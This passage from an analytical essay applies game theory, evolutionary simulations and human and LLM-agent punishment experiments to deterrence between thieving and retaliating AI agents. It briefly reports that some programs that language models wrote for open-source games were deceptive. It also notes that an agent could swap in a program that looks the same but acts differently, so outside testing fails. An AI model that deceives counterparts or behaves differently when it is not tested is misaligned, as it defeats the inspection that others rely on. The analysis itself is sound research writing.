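Game theorists have studied the extreme case in which each player chooses a program that can read the other program's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1. If neither can see the other's program, both cheat. Tennenholtz's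 program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise cheats. If both players choose it, both get 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 0.

CliqueBot is fragile because two such programs cheat each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cheats if it finds none. Löb's theorem in logic implies that two of these programs will both find the proof if the search is long enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Programs can also simulate each other. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), each program has a small chance of acting without running a simulation, so the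 chain of nested simulations eventually ends.

A victim whose code visibly commits it to retaliate can deter a thief in a single encounter, or in the last of a series, where an ordinary threat fails. But the thief learns only r from reading the victim's code. If p is 0.2, the thief still steals unless it must also show its own code.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that making programs visible does not change a game's equilibrium outcomes if both players can secretly swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome is then still mutual cheating. Testing an agent from outside has the same weakness, because the agent may act differently in untested situations.

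However, partial visibility can be enough. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent's identity. In one setting, every equilibrium was mutual cheating when programs could resolve 47 percent of their uncertainty about an opponent's identity, but at 48 percent full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The most cautious programs needed complete information.

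These programs are far simpler than language models. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of one another's code, which might make the idea practical. But in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), some of the programs that language models wrote for such games were deceptive. Publishing code also lets a thief search for cases in which the victim won't retaliate.

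### The race to commit first

Predators can make visible commitments too. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose actions purely for their consequences will want to bind themselves before others do. If the thief first sees that the herder always retaliates, it stays away. If the herder first sees that the thief will attack whatever happens, he gives in, because he would lose 15 by retaliating and prevent nothing. If each commits before seeing the other's commitment, the herder loses 25 and the thief loses 10 every season, indefinitely. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

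Predators may even start with an advantage. A threat to retaliate is a conditional commitment, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that these are usually much harder for an agent to construct alone than unconditional ones. "Always attack" is a simpler rule than "attack whoever robbed me", which also requires the agent to identify the robber.

One reply is that a sensible agent would not reward whoever commits first. Suppose two agents can divide 10 only if they agree, and one commits to demanding 6. If the other thinks 5 is fair, it can accept the demand with probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing. Under this rule, a small disagreement about fairness leads only to occasional refusals. For pure theft the fair demand is zero, so the victim never gives in. The rule prevents the race to commit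 first only if predators know, before they commit, that their victims follow it.

This seems right for agents that reason well and roughly agree about fairness, but nobody has shown that AI agents will do either. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies, define bullying slightly differently and end up at war. The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that superintelligent AI could easily avoid the problem. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends only the narrower claim that a small overlap between commitments need not lead to disaster.

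Agents could also agree that commitments become binding only after a delay, so that each can withdraw after seeing the other's. Another approach makes a collision less damaging. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers a version of the game of chicken in which each player loses 9 if neither swerves. The players agree beforehand to announce their moves and let an agreed rule, which may include payments, determine what happens. If both announce that they will not swerve, each loses only 2. If only one announces that it will swerve, that player gets 3 instead of 1 and the other still gets 5. The incentives keep the same structure, so each should announce what it would otherwise have done, and neither ends up worse off. The players need not agree on who would have won, but they need some way to bind themselves. *Promises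 Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach is visible during play, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon. These do not require anyone to read code, though something must still penalize a breach.

### Making a principal answer for its agent

One remedy is to tie each agent to a verified principal, although Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that remain. Such a tie would help victims in much the same way that clan liability helped herders. A victim that identified the agent would also know its principal, who would still be there after the agent shut down or changed its name. Retaliation could then impose L on the principal, if the victim could reach something the principal valued.

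Deterrence does not require a punished agent to suffer. An agent can be deterred if its principal has built it to subtract expected losses from expected gains, and a principal who has to bear those losses has a good reason to build it that way. This answers part of a broader objection from Hu and colleagues, who argue that reputation cannot discipline language-model agents, partly because a punished agent doesn't suffer or learn from the punishment.

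A principal can set up such a tie without any authority. A company could publish its agent's public key on its website to show that whoever controls the site accepts the agent as its own. Others could trust this if the company had a business to lose. But the company cannot prove in the same way that it has no other agents. Hu and colleagues cite John Douceur's 2002 result that without central certification, one party can always operate under many identities. A principal could therefore acknowledge its honest agents and anonymously send out other agents to steal. Victims could refuse to deal with unacknowledged agents, but that would not stop break-ins, and it would shut out honest newcomers.

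To close this gap, someone must issue credentials that are hard to obtain twice, and networks must reject agents without them. The issuer would not have to judge disputes or punish anyone, so it would not be an outside enforcer, and victims would still have to retaliate themselves. Stolen credentials would remain a danger, because a victim attacked by someone using them would retaliate against the wrong principal. Where courts work, a victim that knows the principal's name could sue instead of retaliating.

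## Models of how honor cultures spread and collapse

So far, the herder has faced a fixed number of thieves. But if revenge keeps his animals safe, his neighbors may copy him, and if theft stops being worthwhile, some thieves will give it up. Revenge then becomes less useful because there are fewer thieves to deter. Population models track such changes by letting successful strategies become more common. *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (McElreath, 2003) treated conflict as an evolutionary problem, and later researchers have simulated whole societies.

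### Ten thousand agents on a grid

*The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* (Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues, 2016) simulates 10,000 people on a square grid. Each could meet their 48 nearest neighbors and, on average, one person further away. A quarter of the population was aggressive and attacked anyone who looked weaker. Another quarter followed an honor strategy and fought back against every attacker, even when they were likely to lose. When attacked, "rational" people fought back only if they seemed stronger than the attacker and otherwise surrendered, while the rest of the population called the police.

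Every agent has a strength, which is its stock of resources, and a reputation, which is how likely others think it is to stand up to an attack and win. Strength decides who is likely to win a fight, but nobody can see it. Agents see only reputations, and use them to decide whom to attack and whether to resist. The outcomes change both quantities:

| The target's response | Target's strength | Target's reputation | Attacker's strength | Attacker's reputation |
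|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights and wins | Medium loss | Large gain | Large loss | Loss |
| Fights and loses | Large loss | Moderate gain | Medium loss | Small gain |
| Gives in | Small loss | Loss | No change | Larger gain than from winning |
| Calls the police, who come | No change | Larger loss than from giving in | Largest loss | Same loss as from losing a fight |
| Calls the police, who don't come | Large loss | Large loss | No change | Largest gain |

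In the model, a weak agent that fights back usually loses more strength than it would by surrendering, but it gains reputation even when it is defeated. With enough fights, its reputation can rise above its real strength. The model therefore assumes that onlookers admire a brave loser, without explaining why they should.

Agents recover a little strength after each step. An agent dies if its strength falls below a set share of the maximum, and others die at random from old age. A new agent replaces each dead one and usually adopts the strategy of one of its contacts, so strategies spread from neighbor to neighbor. Very rarely, it gets a random strategy instead.

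Nowak and colleagues varied the chance that the police would come, from 0 to 100 percent, and the strength needed to survive, from 5 percent of the maximum (a mild environment) to 60 percent (a very harsh one). They ran each combination ten times, for 50,000 steps a run. Honor agents survived in large numbers when the police were unreliable, even in very harsh environments. Once the police came more than half the time, honor agents almost disappeared, even in mild environments, and so did aggressive agents. Rational agents and those that called the police took over.

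A threshold of one half is fairly low for an external enforcer, but it depends on the assumption that the police, when they come, hurt an attacker more than losing a fight would. A platform that caught half of all thieving agents but only suspended their accounts would be a much weaker enforcer than the police in this model.

### Why the aggressors come back

Honor agents and aggressive agents survived under the same conditions, and their numbers rose and fell in turn. In one run, the police came 5 percent of the time and agents needed 25 percent of maximum strength to survive. Clusters of aggressive agents grew until they dominated much of the grid. Small groups of honor agents then formed along the edges of these clusters and spread inward, because their reputations discouraged attacks and gave them time to build up strength. When the honor agents had almost eliminated the aggressive agents,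 rational agents began to replace the honor agents. With few honor agents left, a new cluster of aggressive agents appeared, and the cycle started again.

Nowak and colleagues compare this pattern to the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall together. Honor agents correspond to the foxes, multiplying when there are many aggressors to overcome and declining when there are few. Rational agents do better in quiet periods, presumably because they never fight a stronger opponent, whereas honor agents occasionally start fights and never back down from one.

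Retaliators in this model therefore reduce predation without ending it, because their success removes the reason to be a retaliator. But when the researchers removed honor agents from the simulation and left the police weak, only aggressive agents survived. The aggressors' survival is partly built into the model, because occasional random strategies keep reintroducing them. But only a few return this way, and they spread again because the honor agents have gone. The assumption that aggressors can always reappear also suits AI agents, since anyone can write a new thieving agent at any time.

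Willingness to retaliate helped honor agents only if others could learn of it. In another set of runs, each agent kept the reputation it was born with, whatever it did. Honor agents still fought back every time, but this did not make them seem any tougher. When police were weak, honor agents nearly died out and aggressors took over.

### Predators who can be frightened

The aggressive agents in that simulation attack only those who look weaker, which makes them easy to deter. *The Importance of Being Unearnest* (Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) separates predators of this kind from more stubborn ones. In its model, retaliators cooperate and punish anyone who cheats them. Trusters cooperate but never punish. Egoists cheat and hit back at anyone who punishes them, so they feud with retaliators. Opportunists cheat whenever it is safe and cooperate just enough to satisfy anyone who might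 punish them.

A retaliator and a truster do equally well with partners who cooperate, so which does better overall depends on the mix of opportunists, who can be deterred by the threat of retaliation, and egoists, who cheat anyway. Suppose that full cooperation is worth 6 to each partner, a cheat takes 10 from its victim, a frightened opportunist provides half the usual cooperation, and each side loses 24 in a feud. Against an opportunist, a retaliator gains 3 and a truster loses 10, so the retaliator does better by 13. Against an egoist, the retaliator loses 24 and the truster loses 10, so the retaliator does worse by 14. Retaliators therefore do better than trusters overall only if the ratio of opportunists to egoists is above 14 to 13.

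Hernandez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with different payoffs, each starting with equal numbers of the four types. Agents that accumulated enough resources had offspring, and those that ran out died. They then repeated the exercise with one type missing:

| Starting population | Retaliators | Trusters | Egoists | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 40.5% | 19.1% | 7.3% | 32.7% |
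| No opportunists | 3.5% | 78.6% | 16.8% | – |
| No retaliators | – | 0% | 27.6% | 70.6% |
| No egoists | 42.7% | 20.1% | – | 37.2% |

Removing the opportunists nearly wiped out the retaliators, while removing the egoists, who are the most violent predators, hardly affected them. When opportunists made up only 1 percent of the starting population, they multiplied, and the retaliators still ended up at their usual 40 percent or so. So retaliators depend on predators that choose their victims carefully. This is consistent with the simulation by Nowak and colleagues, in which every aggressor chose its victims by how weak they looked.

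These figures are averages over very different outcomes. The standard deviation for retaliators was 37 percentage points, and in many runs whole types died out, so few of the simulated societies resembled the average. The results also depended on how common retaliators were at the start. They ended up behind opportunists if they began as less than about 12 percent of the population, and overtook them only if they began at about 17 percent or more.

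In a further 3,000 simulations, Hernandez and colleagues found that more severe punishment led to fewer retaliators and more opportunists, because retaliators also suffered more in their feuds. Voluntary cooperation fell, and so did total cooperation, which includes what opportunists contributed out of fear. In the herder's calculation, by contrast, a larger loss L always makes theft less attractive.

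The payoffs in this model assume that opportunists know whom to fear. In reality somebody has to find that out.

### When thieves stop checking

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models predators who must pay to look up a victim's reputation. A predator can rob everyone, rob no one, or pay for the information and rob only those who seem weak. Suppose a thief gains 10 from robbing a herder who doesn't retaliate, loses 10 overall if the herder does, and pays 1 to find out which kind he is facing. The thief does best to rob everyone without checking if fewer than 10 percent of herders retaliate, and to rob no one if more than 90 percent do. Checking is worthwhile only between those thresholds, and never if it costs 5 or more.

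A reputation is therefore worth having only when other people's reputations differ. If nearly all herders are avengers, thieves stop checking reputations and stop stealing. A herder who would never take revenge is then as safe as the rest, so such herders can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, stealing becomes worthwhile again. For this reason, Berger and De Silva prove that a society in which everyone is ready to retaliate is never evolutionarily stable, meaning that it can't reliably resist small numbers of newcomers who behave differently. Only a society where everybody steals and nobody resists is stable in this sense.

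Deterrence can survive, at least if attackers see only how a defender responded to the last attack. As weak defenders become more common, some attackers find it worthwhile to check reputations again, which makes fighting back profitable before deterrence is lost. In one simulation of 10,000 agents, about 70 percent of attackers left everyone alone without checking and about 20 percent checked first. A small amount of theft and fighting continued.

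Longer records made deterrence worse. When attackers can see many past responses, a defender only needs to fight often enough to make attacks unprofitable. In one of Berger and De Silva's examples, that was 40 percent of the time. Defenders drifted toward this rate until they all behaved much alike, so attackers stopped spending resources on information. Defenders who never fought then did best, and attackers who robbed everyone took over. This happened when attackers could see 35 past responses. Giving every AI agent a complete public history, as some propose, could weaken deterrence in the same way, though an agent whose code provably retaliates every time cannot fight less often.

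Their simulations assume that a record is wrong only one time in a thousand. Records of AI agents may be much worse than that, and errors hurt an avenger twice, because thieves rob him by mistake and he must then pay for revenge again. Suppose that each season one thief looks up how the herder responded to his last theft and acts on what he finds, and that the answer is wrong with probability e. An avenger loses 25, including the cost of revenge, in a share e of seasons. A herder who has given up on revenge loses 10 in the remaining share, 1 − e. Revenge is worthwhile if

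15 ≤ (10 − 35e) × d/(1 − d).

With perfect records the herder needs a d of 0.6, as before. He needs about 0.70 if one answer in ten is wrong and 0.83 if one in five is wrong. If more than about 29 percent are wrong, no amount of patience makes revenge worthwhile.

### Patience and the choice of system

Societies can also keep order through conduct reputation. Whether this works better depends partly on how much people care about the future. In the 2022 version of their model, Fouka and Schläpfer compare how much cooperation each system can support when some people give up more than others by cooperating or punishing. Their formulas, with the numbers from their main example, imply that retaliatory reputation keeps 27 percent of encounters cooperative at a discount factor of 0.5, while conduct reputation keeps none. At 0.8 the figures are 51 and 18 percent. At 0.9 conduct reputation is slightly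 ahead, with 62 percent against 59.

Among impatient people, retaliation works better than the threat of losing future partners because it hurts a cheat at once, as in the chain-store game, while the loss of partners comes later. Retaliation also weakens as patience (d) falls, since avengers need patience too, but it weakens more slowly.

Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, appears to predict the opposite. In his model, one player trusts another with something valuable and offers a reward for honesty. A cheated player can take costly revenge, and players can also put effort into gossiping about one another's conduct. Otto predicts that greater patience raises the maximum players will give up for revenge and, beyond a certain point, reduces gossip. His condition for revenge contains the same factor, d/(1 − d), as the herder's.

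The two models disagree less than it seems. Fouka and Schläpfer study how well gossip works when it is free, while Otto studies how much gossip people need when it is costly. If nobody takes revenge and moral rules apply to everyone, Otto's formula implies that the best share of people to tell about a partner's conduct peaks at 25 percent when d is 0.8, then falls to 22 percent at 0.9 and 9 percent at 0.99. It falls because patient people fear even slight damage to their name, so a little gossip is enough to keep them honest. In both models, impatient victims are less willing to accept a loss to take revenge.

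In Otto's model, patience increases revenge only where people hold honor beliefs, meaning that they take a failure to retaliate as a sign of bad character and cheat that person in future. Without these beliefs, revenge does not prevent future cheating, so nobody takes it. Otto tested his predictions on 128 preindustrial societies and on surveys from 272 regions in 46 countries, and found strong support. However, the data are correlational and mostly concern the enforcement of social norms in general, so they provide little evidence about theft between strangers.

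### When the two systems meet

If two groups don't share gossip, members of a group that relies on retaliation cheat outsiders who rely on avoidance. Fouka and Schläpfer find that a common database doesn't solve this if each group goes on recording only what it already records. A member of the retaliating group can look up whether an outsider has been honest, but he still has nothing to lose by cheating. The outsider can look up whether that member is known for punishing, and cooperates out of fear if he is. The avoiding group therefore cooperates with the retaliating group but gets no cooperation in return. If members of the avoiding group can choose whom to meet, they stay away from the retaliating group altogether.

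To test this, Fouka and Schläpfer measured how often revenge and punishment appear in different peoples' folktales. When the gap on this measure between a government's ethnic group and another group in the same country was one standard deviation wider, the probability of armed conflict between them was a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The link remained after they accounted for herding and for differences in how often the tales mention violence or cheating. Folktales are a rough guide to what people gossip about, but the result suggests that a difference in enforcement systems can contribute to conflict separately from a taste for violence. Two developers could produce a similar clash by building agents that check different kinds of records, even if every record were public.

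### What changes with software

In these simulations a strategy needs many births and deaths to spread, but a developer can change the behavior of thousands of agents with one update. If retaliators need to start at around 17 percent of a population, a large developer could bring them to that share in a day. Thieves could multiply just as quickly once retaliators became scarce, so a quiet period might end with little warning. The simulations don't show whether faster copying would smooth out the cycle or make it more violent.

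Simulated aggressors also die permanently if they lose too many fights, which is how honor agents clear an area of them. A software thief can restart at full strength from a stored copy, much as whitewashers escape tit-for-tat players by changing their names. Retaliation then reduces the number of thieves only if it harms their principals enough to make them stop.

In the simulation by Nowak and colleagues, agents can't see each other's strength, but each agent's reputation starts out equal to its actual strength, and everyone automatically sees every later change in that reputation. Others can't tell from a new AI agent's name what computing power or hacking tools it has, and its principal can add or remove these overnight. If others also ignore its record because records are easy to fake, its reputation can't grow however often it retaliates. Honor agents nearly died out in the simulation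 when retaliation couldn't build their reputations.

Berger and De Silva's mathematical model fits software better because it doesn't rely on births and deaths. Instead, players occasionally switch to whatever does best against the current population, as a company might when it updates its agents. Software populations can avoid the slow spread of members who would not fight back, since an unused instruction to retaliate can stay in place for years. But a developer may well remove a feature that is expensive to maintain and that nobody has ever seen used, and thieves would have no reason to notice until one of them tried to steal again.

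## Experiments with people who can punish and hide

In population models, avengers accept losses because the modelers programmed them to. Laboratory experiments test whether paid volunteers in similar positions retaliate at a loss, and whether others behave better because of it. Most of these experiments use a public goods game, in which the offense is free riding, which means sharing in a common fund without paying into it. Free riding is milder than theft, and it hurts everyone in the group, so a free rider faces several possible avengers.

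### Punishing at a loss

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) divided 112 students into groups of four for games of ten rounds. Each round, a student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. In one version of the game, students then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. The first point of punishment cost one token and took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. Further points cost progressively more.

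The researchers prevented the students from gaining reputations. Some groups changed members every round. Others stayed together, but the display listed the members in a different order each time, so nobody could track another member's behavior from one round to the next. The students punished free riders anyway. In the changing groups, contributions averaged 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In the last round of the fixed groups, they averaged 3.2 without punishment and 18.2 with it.

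The punishment was more than severe enough to deter. A student who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44 tokens instead of 32, a gain of 12. Three punishment points would take away 13.2 tokens. In the fixed groups, students who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which would take about 30 tokens from this free rider. Everyone could also see what each student had contributed, so p, the chance of identifying the culprit, was 1.

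Fehr and Gächter ran further sessions in which students knew they would never meet the same person twice. The students punished about as heavily as in the earlier sessions. Many still punished in the final round, whereas Selten's backward reasoning starts from a defender who gives in at the last encounter.

In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 percent less than groups that couldn't. Those with fixed membership were ahead by the fourth round, and those with changing membership by the ninth. An AI agent on a short task might not last long enough to recover such losses.

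### Anger as a commitment

Fehr and Gächter think the students punished because they were angry. They asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 when the others contributed between 14 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4 if the others had contributed only 3 to 7. People who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger from the others, with a median of 7 in the first case. Because the respondents hadn't played, their answers can't show that the angriest players punished most, but punishment, like the imagined anger, was heavier for larger shortfalls.

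The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions make threats credible. Anger deters people only if they expect it, and in the experiment they apparently did. Some groups played ten rounds without the option to punish and then ten with it, and their contributions jumped in the eleventh round, before anyone had punished anyone.

People therefore expect that a stranger might retaliate, because most people get angry. In Kreps and Wilson's model, q, the initial probability that others assign to a defender being tough, is probably far above 1 percent for a human. An AI agent that only compares costs and benefits has no anger to create that expectation, so others can judge its threats only by its history or by code they can read.

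### When the other side hits back

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage to Fehr and Gächter's design in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return. In groups that changed every round, players retaliated after a quarter of the 136 punishments, and about two thirds of the retaliations were at least as severe as the original punishment. Nikiforakis concluded that the threat of retaliation made people less willing to punish free riders.

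In an earlier version of his study, Nikiforakis reports average contributions of 3.59 tokens without punishment and 3.77 with punishment and counter-punishment. The second figure looks too low, because the averages he gives for the three equal-sized sessions imply about 5.0. The final-round results are clearer, with players contributing 3.1 tokens when the other side could retaliate and 9.25 in a single control session where it couldn't. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), found that groups with counter-punishment earned less than groups with no punishment.

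If the herder takes revenge, he has a one-in-four chance of losing 40 to a counterattack. This adds 10 to his expected loss, as much as the fine considered earlier.

Nikiforakis gave players new numbers every round, so nobody could become known for punishing despite the risk of counter-punishment. Fixed identifiers may help. When Andrighetto and colleagues used them in a similar game, they did not find that counter-punishment lowered cooperation, although they relied on a comparison with earlier experiments. Communication mattered most, as groups that could talk contributed and earned more whether or not their members could counter-punish.

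Retaliators may also punish the wrong people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the punishment game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. In some cities, students punished almost nobody except free riders, but in others they were just as harsh toward people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. Average contributions ranged across cities from 29 to 90 percent of the tokens.

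Revenge explains part of this. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was probably a high contributor. Across the 16 cities, the more punishment players received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they gave in the next. Antisocial punishment resembles false alarms in attribution. If cooperating brings as much punishment as free riding, f is as high as p, and the threat of punishment gives nobody a reason to cooperate. Herrmann and colleagues found that in cities with more antisocial punishment, punishing free riders raised their contributions much less.

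Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak rule of law. This counts against the idea that retaliation can replace courts, because retaliation seems to go wrong most often where people most need a replacement. The evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it doesn't show that weak law causes the problem. Designers of AI agents could prevent at least the blind revenge by forbidding retaliation without good evidence of who is responsible.

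### What a record of punishing brings

In most of these experiments, a player could not become known as a punisher, but *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind, 2013) tested a game in which players could. Players decided whether to help one another and could punish those who refused, and observers learned about the punishment. Punishers recovered everything they had spent on punishing, because others helped them more often. The experiment controlled for other kinds of reputation, so observers probably helped punishers because they wanted to avoid being punished, not to reward generosity. This is the clearest laboratory evidence that a reputation for retaliation can earn back the cost of punishing, though the offense was refusing to help, not theft.

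It also fits the results of *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012), which compared two explanations of why people punish and pay attention to reputations. One is that these habits evolved to uphold group norms, and the other is that they evolved because they help individuals gain more from cooperation. Wherever their predictions differed, the players' behavior matched the second explanation.

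A reputation for punishing may deter wrongdoers but also put off potential partners. In the experiments in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022), people could punish someone for wronging a third person, or help the victim. They did more of both when somebody was watching, but helping increased more. When observers chose partners, their preference for helpers was also stronger than their preference for punishers. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* (2023) reports that observers think poorly of punishers whatever the free rider's motive was. An agent that both trades and retaliates could therefore lose customers even if nobody mistakes its retaliation for aggression.

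Paying people to punish can offset their costs, but it undermined cooperation in an experiment with 950 people described in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025). One player received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or split it equally with another. In some versions a third player could take $5 or $10 from the first, and in some of those the third player earned a bonus for doing so. Cooperation probably suffered because someone who profits from punishing may punish fair and unfair players alike. A developer who pays part of an agent's cost of revenge should therefore keep the payment well below the full cost.

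Experimenters have also tested the kind of reputation that Kreps and Wilson described, in which an ordinary player imitates a committed one. *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) traces this work back to Camerer and Weigelt in 1988. The experimenters deliberately make players unsure of one another's preferences, but the results suggest that many players also care about behaving properly, so the real uncertainty is larger than the design introduces. These games mostly concern whether a seller is trustworthy, so they support the general logic of imitation better than its use by a defender who wants to look tough.

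Experiments in which people can take from each other come closer to cattle theft. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports on such a game in four rural Colombian communities, along with one in which people could pay to reduce others' money. People took from and punished those they personally considered selfish. A general reputation for selfishness made a person more likely to be punished in three of the communities, but more likely to be taken from in only one. The researchers did not test whether takers spared people known to punish. A direct test of deterrence would show potential thieves how each victim had responded to earlier thefts, and compare their choices with those of potential thieves who saw no such record.

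### Hidden and discarded names

In *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei tested what people do when they can hide. The 236 participants, recruited at the University of Michigan, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of four, with new random pairs each round. Each round had a 95 percent chance of being followed by another, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95. Mutual cooperation paid each player 25 points, and cheating a cooperator paid 30. In some versions, players could hide their identification number before a round, which kept their choice in that round off their record.

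When hiding was free and only a player's partner could see their number and record what they did, players hid 39.5 percent of the time, and cooperation was 31.9 percentage points lower than in games where everyone had to show a number. When the whole group could see and record, players hid 30 percent of the time, and cooperation was 18.6 percentage points lower. When hiding cost 2 points, players hid only about 3 percent of the time, and cooperation did not differ significantly from games where everyone had to show a number.

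That fee is surprisingly low, because a player who hides and cheats a cooperator gains 5 points and is still 3 points ahead in that round after the 2-point fee. In Feldman and Chuang's model, the fee for a new name has to exceed the whole gain from cheating. Kamei suggests that people are especially drawn to hiding when it is free, as they are to free goods in shops. A program that only compares 5 with 2 would not have that bias, so a fee that works on students may be much too small for AI agents.

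Suspicion of anonymous players should carry over better. When hiding was free and the whole group could see records, players who showed their numbers cooperated with each other 97.5 percent of the time and with those who hid 68.5 percent of the time. Players in this version learned to hide less over the five games. But they could see when a partner was hiding, whereas Kamei (2015), in an earlier version of the study, points out that someone who opens a new account online appears under another name.

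Kamei also mentions that some players may have shown their numbers while retaliating, to become known as tough. The experiment did not test this separately. Retaliating in a prisoner's dilemma means refusing to cooperate, which brings an immediate gain, so it isn't costly retaliation.

Wibral's experiment is closer to whitewashing. He had 288 students at the University of Bonn play buyers and sellers for 20 rounds, with some joining late. A buyer could send a seller up to 10 units, which tripled on the way, and the seller decided how much to return. In two of the three versions, the buyer then rated the seller, and in one of those, sellers could erase their ratings at no cost and reappear as new.

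| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent by buyers | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |

Sellers mostly erased their ratings when they had one more bad rating than good. About 90 percent of the sellers who appeared new after the first round were returning sellers who had erased their ratings, and buyers who trusted them lost 10 percent on average. Sellers who really were new gave buyers a return of 40 percent.

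In Friedman and Resnick's theory, buyers should treat newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive. Buyers did become more cautious, sending new sellers 4.88 units on average instead of 7.38, but sellers with mostly bad ratings still earned more than those with mostly good ones, 20.74 a round compared with 18.39. When ratings were permanent, the two groups earned about the same. Sellers as a group earned as much with erasable ratings as with permanent ones, so buyers bore the whole loss. AI buyers could be stricter than these students were. Wibral calculates that, given how the sellers behaved, buyers would have done best to send newcomers nothing, but this would also have shut out the honest ones.

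A lasting name doesn't have to reveal who is behind it. In *Doing Good in the Digital World* (Guo, 2023), 308 people, mostly students, played a public goods game without punishment in fixed groups of four for 32 rounds. Some players had no identifier. Others appeared under a random three-digit number, a cartoon avatar they had designed or their own photograph. Groups with identifiers saw each contribution either next to the contributor's identifier or in a separate list ranked by size. When players had no identifiers and saw only the group's total, they contributed everything they had 16.6 percent of the time. This rose to 38.6 percent with identifiers and a ranked list, and to 62.3 percent when each contribution appeared next to an identifier.

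Identifying players by number or by photograph made no detectable difference, although only a photograph would have let players recognize a free rider outside the laboratory. For AI agents, this suggests that a public key could support a reputation without naming the principal. But Guo's players could not exchange their numbers for new ones. Guo also attributes their behavior to both reciprocity and concern for their image. A designer can program reciprocity into an agent, but a principal has little reason to care about the agent's image under a key the principal plans to discard.

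## Language-model agents in reputation and punishment games

Many people will pay to punish a free rider they will never meet again, apparently out of anger. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so agents built on them might do the same. But developers train these models to be helpful, and experimenters often instruct them to maximize their own earnings. Researchers have tested such agents in many of the laboratory games that people play. Most of this work tests conduct reputation, and much of it used small or now outdated models.

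### Paying to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not, a choice that an earlier experiment had given people. Members of the first group received 20 extra tokens a round to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the other agent one token, and each token spent on punishment cost the other agent three.

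In the earlier experiment, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All nine model set-ups rewarded more often than they punished. GPT-4o almost never punished, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B punished roughly once for every 20 rewards. OpenAI's o3-mini came closest to people, with 0.88 punishments per reward at its highest reasoning setting, but that figure comes from a single run.

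The Llama agents nevertheless contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than the people did. Agents running on o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), contributed only 5.4. So agents can cooperate at high levels without much punishment. But rewards are a poor substitute for retaliation against a thief, because paying one thief not to steal gives others a reason to demand protection money too.

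The researchers reshuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could become known for punishing. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments couldn't build such a reputation either, but they still punished, so the reshuffling alone may not explain the agents' lack of punishment.

Revenge for punishment was also hard to find. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the game from Herrmann and colleagues' 16-city study on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. The largest had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The option to punish raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones.

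People who punish high contributors do so partly for revenge. Teo tested whether the agents did too by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Two of the models that punished high contributors did so from the first round, before they could have been punished themselves.

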